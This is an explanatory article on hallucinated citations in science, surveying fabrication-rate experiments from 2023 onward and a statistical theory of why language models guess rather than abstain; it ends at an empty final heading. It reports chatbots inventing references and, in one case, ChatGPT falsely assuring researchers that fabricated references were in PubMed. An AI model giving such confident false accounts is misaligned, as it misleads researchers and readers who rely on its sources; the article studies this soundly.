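# Hallucinated citations in the scientific literature and why language models guess instead of admitting uncertainty

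## What a citation is and what it means for a language model to invent one

A hallucinated citation is a reference, produced by a language model, to a work that does not exist. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and researchers use them to search the literature, draft manuscripts and format bibliographies. The models occasionally invent references in the process, and some of these are published. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in *Nature*, gives a rough estimate that more than 110,000 of the about 7 million publications from 2025 cite an apparently nonexistent work. One prominent explanation is that developers train and test language models in ways that reward guessing confidently over admitting ignorance.

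### What a reference contains

When the author of a scientific paper writes that a treatment works and cites a trial, the citation tells readers where to find the evidence. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, describe citations as supporting an author's claims, directing readers to earlier work and crediting other scholars. The standard measures of academic success, such as a journal's impact factor, also depend on citations. A reference to a nonexistent paper gives the claim no support, and readers who look for the paper cannot find it.

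A real paper shows the parts of a citation. *Implicit theories and youth mental health problems* (Schleider, Abel and Weisz, 2015) pooled studies of how young people's beliefs about whether personal traits can change relate to their mental health. A full reference to it gives the three authors, the year, the title, the journal (*Clinical Psychology Review*), the volume (35), the pages (1–9) and the DOI (10.1016/j.cpr.2014.11.001). A DOI, or digital object identifier, is a permanent code for one document. The digits before the slash identify the organisation that registered it, and the publisher chooses the rest. Entering the code on the DOI system's website should lead to the document.

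Most of the information in a citation is redundant, since the title or the DOI alone would usually be enough to find the paper. The redundancy is useful because a reader can still find the work when one part is wrong.

### The databases behind the checks

People usually check whether a cited work exists by searching a handful of databases.

Most scholarly publishers register their DOIs with an organisation called Crossref. With each DOI, the publisher deposits a record of the authors, title, journal and so on. Crossref's *Stats Page* (2026) listed 182 million records on 24 April 2026, about 123 million of them for journal articles. The records come mainly from over 24,000 member organisations in more than 160 countries, according to Crossref's *2026 public data file now available* (2026).

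The US National Library of Medicine runs PubMed, which covers biomedicine and the life sciences. PubMed holds citations and abstracts but no full text, according to its entry in the US government's data catalogue, *MEDLINE/PubMed Citations*.

OpenAlex is broader, with over 320 million works according to its *Works Overview*, including articles, books, datasets, dissertations and preprints (papers that authors post online before peer review). It started from a large dataset that Microsoft released when it closed its academic index in 2021, and it adds records from Crossref, PubMed, university repositories and other open sources.

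Google Scholar and the Allen Institute for AI's Semantic Scholar are search engines for academic literature. Google Scholar has the widest coverage, including works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. An entry there is therefore weaker evidence that a work exists than a publisher's record is.

All of these have gaps. Older works and articles in small regional journals often have no DOI, and a search can miss a real paper because its reference is formatted unusually. A reference that an automated search fails to find is an unmatched reference, and it may still be real. To check whether references were real, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, began with Google Scholar, then searched for the full author list, then for the full title. They repeated this in Google, Scopus, PubMed and the library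 catalogue WorldCat. They counted a reference as fabricated only if they also failed to find it in the relevant volume and issue of the journal and on the publisher's website.

### How a language model comes to write a reference

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it computes a probability for each word or fragment of a word that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The model generates a reference the same way it generates a poem or a recipe, starting with a surname, then initials that often follow that surname, then a likely co-author, a year and a title.

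Developers set the model's parameters in two stages. During pretraining, an algorithm processes an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters so that the model gives this text a higher probability. This produces a base model, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats as an approximation to the distribution of language in the training text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, often by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a grader marks as correct.

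Neither stage gives the model a catalogue of papers to consult. Its "memory" is whatever its parameters have absorbed. That can be enough for a famous paper, whose details recur so often in the training text that the correct continuation becomes by far the most likely. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked three models with web search on for the bibliographic details of 931 papers. OpenAI's GPT-5 skipped the search for 49 of them, nearly all heavily cited, and still got 85.1% of their details right.

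For rare details, however, a language model produces something that looks like an answer whether or not its parameters hold the right one. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek's model gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" and placed it at Harvard in 2005, while Meta's Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" and placed it at MIT in 2007. All three titles are plausible for a dissertation in Kalai's field, but all are wrong, and Kalai finished the dissertation in 2001.

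A search engine compares a query with stored records and returns the ones that match. If none match, it can return an empty page. A language model produces the equivalent, "I don't know", only if that is a likely continuation of the text. Declining to answer instead of guessing is called abstention. Language models do not reliably abstain, even when asked to. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

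Whether a model abstains is separate from its calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model assigns a probability of 70% to each of a hundred answers, about seventy of them should be correct. Such a model could accurately assign a title a probability of 5% and still output it because nothing else scored higher, and the user would see the title without the probability.

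It helps to give the model retrieval, which means looking up documents in a database or on the web before answering. The model still composes the reference word by word, but with the search results added to its input. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, 50.9% of the entries were right in every detail. Most of the faults were mild. The models left out 10.1% of the details they should have given, and only 1.8% of the details had no traceable source. A lookup by DOI avoids the problem because ordinary software copies the publisher's record instead of a model writing the reference.

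### Four kinds of faulty citation

In the clearest case, the model invents the whole reference. Kathryn Weber-Boer, of the research-data company Digital Science, told Naddaf and Quill that sometimes every component of a reference is made up, even in published articles.

More often the model combines real elements, such as an actual researcher, an actual journal, and a title made of phrases common in the field. Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI sells citation-checking software, calls these "Frankenstein" citations. The journal is usually real. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, found that only 2% of the nonexistent articles in their sample were attributed to a nonexistent journal. Like wholly invented references, these are hallucinated citations because the cited work does not exist. When an auditor finds one in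 a published paper and cannot tell what produced it, "nonexistent reference" is the more careful term.

A corrupted reference points to a real work but gets details wrong. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, learned in early 2026 that an article in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. He did not recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but it listed the journal as *Nature*, which had never published the work, and the DOI did not lead to the preprint. One of the article's authors told Naddaf and Quill that a language model had suggested the reference and that it had slipped in during drafting. The journal corrected the reference in March.

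The fourth kind is the unsupported citation, in which the work exists and the details may be flawless, but the work does not make the claim. Baethge and Jergas give an example from an early study of the problem: an author stated that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span, and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. A database check cannot catch this error, so somebody has to read the source.

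There is no sharp line between an assembled reference and a corrupted one, so researchers have to choose where to draw it. Linardon and colleagues counted a reference as real if an existing publication closely matched both its title and its authors, even if the volume, pages or DOI were wrong. Cabanac's case would be hard to classify under that rule. A stricter rule counts some "corrupted" references as "nonexistent", which raises the fabrication rate (the share of generated references that point to no existing work) even though the model's output is the same.

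A reference with a working DOI can still be fabricated. Of the 33 DOIs that OpenAI's GPT-4o attached to fabricated references in the experiment by Linardon and colleagues, 21 were valid but led to unrelated articles.

### An invented reference, part by part

During a 2025 study, an AI model generated a reference to an article that does not exist. Naddaf and Quill reprint the reference, which lists J. L. Schleider, M. R. Abel and J. R. Weisz as authors, 2022 as the year, and "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions" as the title. It places the article in volume 18 of the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, on pages 351–378, and includes a DOI.

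The same three authors, in the same order, wrote the 2015 paper on implicit theories described above. The subject also suits them, as Jessica Schleider is a leading researcher on single-session interventions, which are designed to do some good in one meeting because many patients never come back for a second. *Little Treatments, Promising Effects?* (Schleider and Weisz, 2017) pooled 50 randomised trials of such treatments for young people. The citation's title also resembles that of a 2020 article, "Future directions in single-session youth mental health interventions", which is on the reading list for the webinar *Scaling single session interventions to bridge gaps in mental healthcare ecosystems* (Schleider, 2023).

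The journal is real, it publishes surveys of this type, and its volume 18 came out in 2022, but the page numbers belong to other articles. In the contents list of Annual Reviews' *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* (2022), an article on recurrent depression takes up pages 329–357 and one on suicide among African American adolescents takes up pages 359–385. The invented article would begin in the middle of the first and end in the middle of the second. Nothing in the volume deals with single-session interventions.

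The DOI, 10.1146/annurev-clinpsy-081219-102012, is the most convincing part. It leads nowhere, but a real article in the same volume, on the training of clinical psychologists, has the same DOI except for the last six digits, which are 092500.

This could easily fool a specialist. The details a psychologist would remember (who works on what, with whom, and where such reviews appear) are all correct, and the errors are in details that nobody memorises. The journal could also plausibly have commissioned such an article. In 2025 it published a real review of the subject, *Single-Session Interventions for Mental Health Problems and Service Engagement*, and Northwestern University's press release, *Single session interventions significantly reduce mental health issues for youth and adults* (2025), quotes Schleider on the findings. A reader who half remembered that review might accept the invented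 one as an earlier version. Clicking on the DOI would have shown within seconds that the citation was wrong.

### Citation errors before language models

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, told Naddaf and Quill that inaccurate citations were already common before generative AI. The usual errors were misspelled names and wrong years, journal titles or DOIs.

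The 2015 paper on implicit theories illustrates this. Later that year, two of its three authors, Schleider and Weisz, cited it in *Implicit Theories Relate to Youth Psychopathology, But How?* (2015). The reference list gives the title as "Implicit self-theories and youth mental health problems" and the volume as 45 instead of 35. A publication list at Harvard, where the work was done, has another version of the title, *Implicit theories and mental health problemsin youths*, with two words run together. These errors do little harm because the authors, the year and most of the title are right, and a search on any of them finds the paper. No search will find the 2022 article on single-session interventions. A few references to nonexistent works circulated before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but people typically made errors by miscopying a real record.

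Errors of content were more serious, and also common. Baethge and Jergas combined 46 studies that had checked some 32,000 citations in medical writing against their sources, and found that 16.9% were wrong in some way and 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source. The rate varied widely between studies, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but it showed no improvement since research began in the 1980s. The citations date from 1984 to 2022, so almost all the errors were made by people. The studies checked whether sources supported the claims that cited them, so the rate cannot serve as a baseline for how often authors cited papers that did not exist.

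## First experiments on invented references, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within three months researchers were asking it for references and looking each one up. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the rates below are out of date. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, a 2026 test, found that 7.13% of 2,736 references were fabricated. Later papers still quote the early figures, which need careful reading because no two experiments measured quite the same thing.

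### ChatGPT and Bard in 2023

*Learning to Fake It* (Gravel, D'Amours-Gravel and Osmanlliu, 2023) reports a February 2023 test of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The researchers asked it 20 questions taken from studies that leading medical journals had published at the end of 2022, and followed each with "Do you have references for this?" They had planned to have experts rate the references' relevance, but after failing to find the first six articles, they instead checked whether the references existed. Of the 59 they checked, 41 (69%) did not exist.

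The invented references looked convincing. All 59 titles suited the question, and 56 of the references named a recognised organisation or an author who had published on a related topic. Challenging ChatGPT helped little. When the researchers could not find two references on joint replacement and the diabetes drug metformin, they asked ChatGPT whether the references were real. It replied that both were in PubMed and supplied links, but the links led to unrelated papers. In another conversation, it apologised and advised checking the references.

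The questions were hard because ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021, so it could not have included the studies that the questions came from. But in *The utility of ChatGPT in the assessment of literature* (2023), a paper on preventing migraine, ChatGPT also produced credible-looking studies for drugs that have no role in treating migraine. Of its 115 citations, 66% were not real publications.

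Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, had GPT-3.5 write 30 short papers for a general audience. Each covered one of three themes (prevention, recent advances or healthcare disparities) in one of ten medical specialties. The prompt required at least three references, each with its PubMed identification number. Of the 115 references GPT-3.5 produced, 47% did not exist, 46% were real but contained errors, and 7% were entirely correct. So few were entirely correct partly because over 90% of the references had the wrong identification number. The fabrication rate was 66% for healthcare disparities and about 35% for the other two themes. By specialty, it ranged from 10% in immunology to 75% in pulmonology, but these figures are unreliable because each specialty had only nine to fourteen references.

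In the first week of April 2023, Walters and Wilder gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same 42 essay topics, typical of those first-year university students write about, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. They told each model to act as an academic researcher and write about 2,000 words with at least five scholarly sources. GPT-3.5 gave 222 references, of which 55% were fabricated, and GPT-4 gave 414, of which 18% were fabricated. Among the real references, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantive errors.

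Most of the improvement was in journal articles, where the fabrication rate fell from 73% to 18%. For book chapters the rate was 70% with both models, though they cited only 33 chapters in total. Only one of the 84 essays, written by GPT-3.5, came with a warning that its bibliography entries were samples and "not meant to represent actual sources".

A few months later, Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, gave chatbots a harder task. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question that meet stated criteria. The researchers took 11 reviews of treatments for the rotator cuff, a group of shoulder muscles and tendons, gave each chatbot the criteria, and asked for the randomised trials that met them. By their count, 39.6% of GPT-3.5's 139 references were hallucinated, as were 28.6% of GPT-4's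 119 and 91.4% of the 104 from Bard, the Google chatbot since renamed Gemini. Bard seemed to reuse wording across titles. In one example, four out of five opened with the same nine words about tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding.

The real references were not much use either. The 11 reviews included 109 studies, of which GPT-4 found 15 and Bard none. The prompt had asked for randomised trials, but about half of GPT-4's real references were other kinds of paper. The study's design may also have encouraged padding, because the researchers ran each request with and without a minimum number of papers and kept the longer answer. For one review that had found only three eligible studies, GPT-4 returned seven references.

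### GPT-4o and the familiarity of the topic

The earlier experiments compared models and, to some extent, subjects. Linardon and colleagues tested whether, within a single field, the fabrication rate depends on how well known the topic is. In June 2025 they had OpenAI's GPT-4o write literature reviews on three mental disorders. Major depressive disorder is widely known and heavily researched, binge eating disorder is less so, and body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance, is the least known.

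For each disorder, they requested one general review, covering causes, effects on society and treatments, and one specialised review of digital treatments. The disorders also differed in how many trials of digital treatments there were to cite, with more than 100 for depression, about a dozen for binge eating disorder, and fewer still for body dysmorphic disorder. They entered each prompt in a fresh session and asked for about 2,000 words and at least 20 peer-reviewed citations, preferably from the last ten years.

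GPT-4o produced 176 references, of which 35 (19.9%) were fabricated. The table gives the number of fabricated references in each review.

| Disorder | General review | Specialised review | Both reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |
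| All three | 17 of 102 (17%) | 18 of 74 (24%) | 35 of 176 (20%) |

The familiarity of the disorder made a large difference. GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on depression and nearly 30% on binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder. The effect of a specialised prompt is much less clear. Overall, GPT-4o invented 17% of the references in general reviews and 24% in specialised ones, a gap that could easily be chance. The gap was statistically significant only for binge eating disorder, and for body dysmorphic disorder the specialised reviews had the lower rate.

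Of the 141 real references, 64 (45%) contained at least one error, most often in the DOI. Familiarity mattered here too, with 64% of the real references on depression free of errors, compared with 60% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. The specialised prompt again had no consistent effect, as it was associated with more errors for depression and fewer for body dysmorphic disorder. Together, the fabricated and faulty references made up 99 of the 176, or 56%, which is less than the "nearly two-thirds" in the paper's abstract.

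Linardon and colleagues suggest that less visible topics are sparse in the training data, which fits the link between rarity and error in the theory of why models hallucinate. Their own evidence for this is limited because they ran each prompt only once, giving six responses in total. References within one response are not independent, so statistical tests that treat all 176 as separate observations will make the differences look more certain than they are.

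### Why the rates differ so much

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, put the rates from experiments between 2023 and 2025 at 19.9% to 91.4%. The lower figure is GPT-4o's in the mental health reviews, and the higher is Bard's on the rotator cuff. The full range is slightly wider. GPT-4's rate on student essays was 18%, and Walters and Wilder list six earlier studies with rates from 17% (Athaluri and colleagues, in medicine) to 94% (Day, in geography, with only 18 references).

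The choice of model explains much of this variation. Given identical prompts, GPT-3.5's share of fabricated references was three times GPT-4's in one experiment, and Bard's was more than three times GPT-4's in another.

The rate of invented references also varies by field, even when researchers hold everything else fixed. *GhostCite* (2026) later tested models across the subfields of computer science and found an average rate across all models ranging from 28.8% in computation and language to 80.2% in digital libraries. DeepSeek's model, the best overall, had a rate of 2.6% in computer vision and 52.5% in another subfield.

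Small changes to the prompt can considerably shift the rate of hallucinated references. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten newer models for either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references. The models hallucinated 74.1% of references when asked for recent work and 55.0% when asked for seminal work, and every model did worse on recent work. The prompts in the earlier experiments differed far more. An essay on Stonehenge can draw on any well-known book on the subject, whereas a request for randomised trials of one shoulder treatment has only a handful of right answers.

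Differing definitions are the least visible reason that reported rates vary. Chelli and colleagues counted a reference as hallucinated if any two of the title, first author and year were wrong. They would therefore count a reference with the exact title of a real trial but the wrong first author and year as hallucinated, while Bhattacharyya and colleagues could have classed it as real but inaccurate. *Examining the Validity of ChatGPT in Identifying Relevant Nephrology Literature* (2023) reports that 31% of 610 references were fabricated and classes another 7% as "incomplete". Counting those as fabricated would raise the rate to 38%. *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (2024) mainly reports a score based on the separate parts of each reference, which can't be converted into a fabrication rate.

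Naser used an automated check that compared each reference with three databases, scored the match from 0 to 100, and counted the reference as real in the headline rates only if it scored at least 80. A follow-up check of 75 references that had scored between 65 and 79 found that 71 were genuine. The headline rates of invented references are therefore too high, perhaps by a lot, depending on how many references fell into that band.

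The mix of publications also affects the rate. GPT-3.5's 55% on the student essays combines 73% for articles and 23% for books, so a prompt that asked only for articles would have produced a higher rate. Rao and Callison-Burch also note that earlier evaluations generally tested models without the web search that researchers now commonly use.

Zhao and colleagues regard these rates as a likely upper bound on the share of invented references in published papers, because the experiments test a model in isolation, while in practice some authors check the references it gives them.

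### Asking the model about its own references

These researchers all found the invented references by searching outside the model. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023), Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues tried to find them using only the model that had produced them. Three chatbots later gave incorrect titles for the dissertation of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's four authors.

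The idea comes from police interviews. Detectives question witnesses separately and ask open questions, because witnesses who are making something up can all say yes to "Was he holding a gun?" but will struggle to invent the same detailed description. A model in a fresh session has no access to what it answered in the last one, so several sessions can stand in for several witnesses. The procedure was as follows:

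1. The researchers drew 200 topics at random from a standard classification of computer science. They asked each of six models for the titles of five existing references on each topic, which gave 1,000 titles per model.
2. They searched Bing for each title in quotation marks and labelled it hallucinated if the search returned nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with Bing on at least 99.
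3. They asked the model that had produced a title whether the work existed, ten times over, and recorded the share of answers that were yes. They tried three wordings. One asked outright, another mentioned that a language model had generated the title, and the last also showed other references for comparison.
4. In three separate sessions, they asked the same model who had written the work.
5. They had the model compare the lists of authors in pairs and estimate the overlap from 0 to 100%. The average overlap was the title's consistency score. An answer that contained no authors counted as no overlap.

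Their example is the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". When asked whether the paper existed, the model answered yes. When asked who wrote it, the model named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one session, and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another. The model would also answer yes for a real paper, but the inconsistent author lists suggest that it invented this one.

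By the Bing labels, 46.8% of GPT-4's titles were hallucinated, compared with 59.6% for ChatGPT, 73.6% for the older GPT-3, and between 66% and 77% for three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. GPT-4's rate was far higher than its 18% on student essays the same year, probably because many of the topics were narrow.

The researchers measured each test by its area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen real title scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For GPT-4, the outright question reached 0.887 and the question about authors 0.878. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama, asking about authors worked better than any of the direct questions. Combining both kinds of question worked best for every model, but the tests were not effective for GPT-3 or the two smaller Llamas.

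The paper lists random samples of titles GPT-4 produced, with their consistency scores. Of 30 invented titles, 26 scored zero, meaning the three answers about the authors had nothing in common. Of 30 real titles, 19 got the maximum score and two scored zero.

Some invented references passed the test because their titles suggested an author. GPT-4 made up "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and in all three sessions attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. This is a serious weakness, since hallucinated citations so often combine pieces of real ones. Asking directly tended to fail on titles that just sounded plausible, such as a survey of a topic no one has surveyed.

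Even so, GPT-4 clearly had a usable signal of its own uncertainty. It consulted no outside source, so the information that distinguished real titles from invented ones must have been in its parameters. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that hallucination is not entirely a training problem, and that generating text from the same model differently could reduce it. This inference is reasonable for GPT-4 but weak for the smaller models, which had little signal to use.

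A model can have a high AUC and still give false assurances, like ChatGPT's that its metformin references were in PubMed, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a model's answer is yes nine times out of ten for invented titles and every time for real ones. Its scores would separate the two perfectly, yet anyone who asked once about an invented title would probably get a false yes. Such a model is badly calibrated but still holds information about which titles are real. Extracting it takes many questions per reference, and Agrawal and colleagues call their methods "only partially reliable and impractically expensive". A database search is more accurate for references. The test is more interesting for claims that no database covers, though nobody had yet shown that it works as well there.

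Naser later found a simpler version of the same signal in newer models. Of the references that a model gave in at least two of three runs of the same prompt, 88.9% were real. The share was 95.6% for references that at least three different models gave.

Filters of this kind can reject real references. In the samples from ChatGPT, 8 of the 30 real titles scored zero, among them *Statistical Inference: An Integrated Approach*, because the model could produce the title of a real book but not a consistent list of its authors. When a model has learned so little about a real work, its answers about it look much like its answers about an invented one.

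## Why training leaves a model prone to invent rare references

GPT-4's parameters held information that separated real titles from invented ones, yet it still output invented ones. According to one statistical theory, this happens because pretraining adjusts a model to predict text, and a model that predicts text well will sometimes generate falsehoods, even if its training text contains none.

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved the first version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Two years later they extended it with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang in a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. *Nature* published a revised version of the preprint in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The main theorems are the same, but Theorem 2 of the preprint is Theorem 3 in *Nature*.

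### Why good prediction produces false statements

Kalai and Vempala's example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. People often post such things, so a good predictor of text has to give some probability to sentences like this, including ones not in its training data. But there are far more possible combinations of person, food, place and day than lunches anyone actually ate. If the model generates such a sentence by itself, it will almost certainly be false.

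Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary because nothing else in the training text settles whether they are true. By contrast, a model can learn a rule of arithmetic and apply it to new numbers. Kalai and colleagues compare arbitrary facts to photos of pets labelled with each pet's birthday. No algorithm could learn to predict the birthdays from the photos, although one could learn to tell cats from dogs.

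A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only repeats error-free training text. But both predict text very poorly, because they assign almost no probability to true sentences that were not in their training text. The theory therefore has to show that a model that predicts well must make errors.

### Generation as a yes-or-no question

Kalai and colleagues link text generation to the simpler task of deciding whether a given piece of text is valid. Researchers have studied such yes-or-no classification for decades and understand well when it fails. Because the two tasks are linked, the conditions that make classification fail also lead to errors in generation.

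Take a finite set of plausible texts, such as every statement that gives a particular person's birthday. Some are valid and the rest are errors, and the training text contains only valid ones. In the classification test, half the items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any base model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to label a text valid if the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and to label it an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

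err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the rule labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid texts and of errors.
- δ is the miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model generates texts above the 1/|E| threshold and how often such texts occur in the training distribution.

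The factor of two comes from the way the test mixes valid texts and errors. If the rule labels an error as valid, that error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice that. The rule can also reject valid texts because the model gives them too little probability. If these make up 30% of the training distribution, they make up 15% of the test. If δ is zero, the model also generates below-threshold text 30% of the time. Nearly all of that text must be errors, because there are only |V| valid texts and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|.

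For birthdays, the bound can be almost exact. A model that has learned that people have birthdays, but no actual dates, might give every date the same probability. Each statement's probability then falls just below the threshold, so the rule rejects them all, including the valid half of the test, and err_iiv is 0.5. With 364 wrong dates for every right one and δ at zero, the bound gives an error rate of at least 99.73%. Random guessing among 365 dates has the same error rate, to two decimal places.

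### Why δ is small after pretraining

The bound subtracts δ from the error rate, so it would be useless if δ were large. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes δ small.

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives the training text a higher probability. Consider a model that generates above-threshold text 60% of the time, when such text makes up 70% of the training distribution. Its δ, the difference between the two, is 0.1. Multiplying all the above-threshold probabilities by a number slightly greater than 1, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1, would improve the model. Kalai and colleagues show that the rate at which this adjustment changes the loss is exactly δ in size. If δ is not zero, an easy improvement remains, and training that has settled at a minimum should already have made it. The argument assumes that the model is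 flexible enough to make the adjustment.

A small δ is a weak requirement, so the theorem applies more widely. The requirement compares two averages at a single threshold, and a model can meet it while predicting badly. A weather forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day is calibrated in a similar sense, but that forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

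There is some direct evidence that base models are calibrated. In OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely after pretraining, but much less closely after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. This measure of calibration differs from δ, though, and the questions had only four possible answers.

### Facts that appear only once

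The bound depends on how often the yes-or-no test gives the wrong answer. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues estimate this error rate with a method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953.

Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 1,000 birds, and 50 of them belong to species that appear in the log just once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The reasoning is that any bird in the log would have been new to someone who had seen just the other 999 only if its species appears once. The estimate is very accurate for large samples. With 100 million observations, it is within 0.06 percentage points of the truth with 99% probability, according to a guarantee in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

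The equivalent in training data is the singleton rate, the share of training examples that state a fact found only once in the data. It estimates how often new text from the same source would state a fact missing from the training data.

Theorem 2 applies this to an idealised set of facts. Each prompt, such as a request for someone's birthday, has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of all the others. The training data pairs a prompt with either its correct answer or "I don't know", and both count as valid. For any model trained on N examples, with a probability of at least 99%:

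err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has, and ln is the natural logarithm.

The proof rests on prompts whose answers never appeared in training. The model's output cannot depend on those answers, so we can treat them as if they were chosen at random after training. On these prompts the yes-or-no rule does no better than a coin toss, so err_iiv is at least about half the probability of meeting such a prompt, and the first bound doubles that. We cannot observe the probability of meeting such a prompt directly, but anyone with the training data can estimate it by computing the singleton rate. The term containing N allows for an unrepresentative sample.

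Including "I don't know" in the training text does not remove the problem. Kalai and colleagues show that the bound is nearly the best possible by constructing a calibrated model that memorises every answer in its training data. For unseen prompts, the model outputs "I don't know" as often as that response occurs in the training distribution and otherwise guesses at random. Its error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate.

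### A worked example

A hypothetical training set has 100 million examples, each stating one detail of a reference, such as an article's page range. In 20 million of them, the detail appears in no other example, so the singleton rate is 0.20. Every prompt has at least 1,000 plausible wrong answers, and the model is calibrated, so δ = 0.

1. The term for wrong answers is 2/1,000, or 0.002.
2. The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18.4 and its square root is 10,000, so the sampling term is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or about 0.015.
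3. The error rate is therefore at least 0.20 − 0.002 − 0.015, or about 0.18.

A base model trained on this data would get at least 18% of such details wrong, and the memorising model at most about 20%. With one million examples and the same singleton rate, the minimum falls to about 8%. With 10,000 examples, the sampling term is larger than the singleton rate, so the theorem gives no minimum.

The singleton rate of 0.20 is an assumption for illustration. The 18% is not a fabrication rate, because a real article cited with the wrong page range is a corrupted reference rather than a hallucinated one.

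### How well references fit the theory

Some details of a reference, such as the page range and the final digits of the DOI, are close to the idealised facts because nothing else about the article determines them. A model that has not learned them must guess. Other details are partly predictable, since a journal's volume number usually follows from the year, the start of a DOI follows from the publisher, and a title tends to suit its authors. The invented article on single-session interventions fits this pattern, with plausible authors and a baseless page range. Predictability helps a model with the details of real papers, but it also lets the model compose a convincing title for a paper that does not exist.

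A request for papers on a topic also has many right answers, whereas Theorem 2 assumes one. The general bound still applies to such requests in principle, as does Kalai and Vempala's original theorem, which can treat a whole citation as one fact.

Kalai and Vempala themselves pointed out a more serious problem. Researchers want people to find their work, so even a paper that nobody cites will usually appear on a CV, a university web page and several indexes. Few references should therefore be singletons, except perhaps very recent ones. Kalai and Vempala concluded that there is no statistical reason why pretraining must lead a model to invent references. The version in *Nature* also says that references should have a low singleton rate. So by Kalai and Vempala's own account, the best-known theory of hallucination does not explain the typical hallucinated citation.

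Their alternative explanation is that the model itself is poor at the task. An older example is the trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of" to predict whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If both prompts are equally common, it will therefore be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

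Modern models do not have that weakness, but they may lack capacity. Their parameters must encode bibliographic details along with everything else in the training text, so even a detail that appeared several times may not be stored exactly, as it would be in a database built from the same text.

The singleton and capacity explanations both predict more errors on obscure references. Linardon and colleagues found that GPT-4o invented more references on less familiar disorders, and Naser found that models do worse on recent work. Both findings are consistent with either explanation. To tell the explanations apart, one needs to know how often each fact appeared in training.

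### Experiments with controlled data

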